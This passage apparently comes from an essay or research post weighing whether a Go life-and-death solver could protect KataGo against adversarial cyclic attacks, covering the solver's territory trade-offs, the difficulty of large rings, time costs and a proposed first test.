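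The solver eventually found the right answer anyway. Its network only decides which moves to try first, so a bad estimate can delay a proof but can't make it wrong. This is the main attraction of solvers as a defence against adversaries, who win by exploiting the network's mistakes.

Another problem was that the solver tries to live regardless of how much territory it keeps. In one position, it sacrificed two stones and lived in a small area, which the book counts as a failure. This might matter less in a cyclic attack, because KataGo is usually far ahead before it loses the ring. It could often give up some points to save the ring and still win.

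The ring's size is a more serious obstacle. The book's problems mostly concern compact groups, while a ring can stretch across much of the board and its survival may depend on several surrounding groups. The relevance zone could then cover so much of the board that it excludes few moves. Spending five minutes on each of KataGo's 175 moves in a long game would also take more than 14 hours, so the program would need to decide when to check. If it used its own value head to decide, it might never check the ring.

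If the solver can't prove within the time limit that a ring lives, the program also can't tell whether the ring is in danger or the proof is just too long. Shih and colleagues did not try their solver on rings or use it to protect a program during play. A first test could use the ten positions in which Wang and colleagues' Go expert identified KataGo's last chance to win, since KataGo failed to solve at least one of them even with 500,000 visits.
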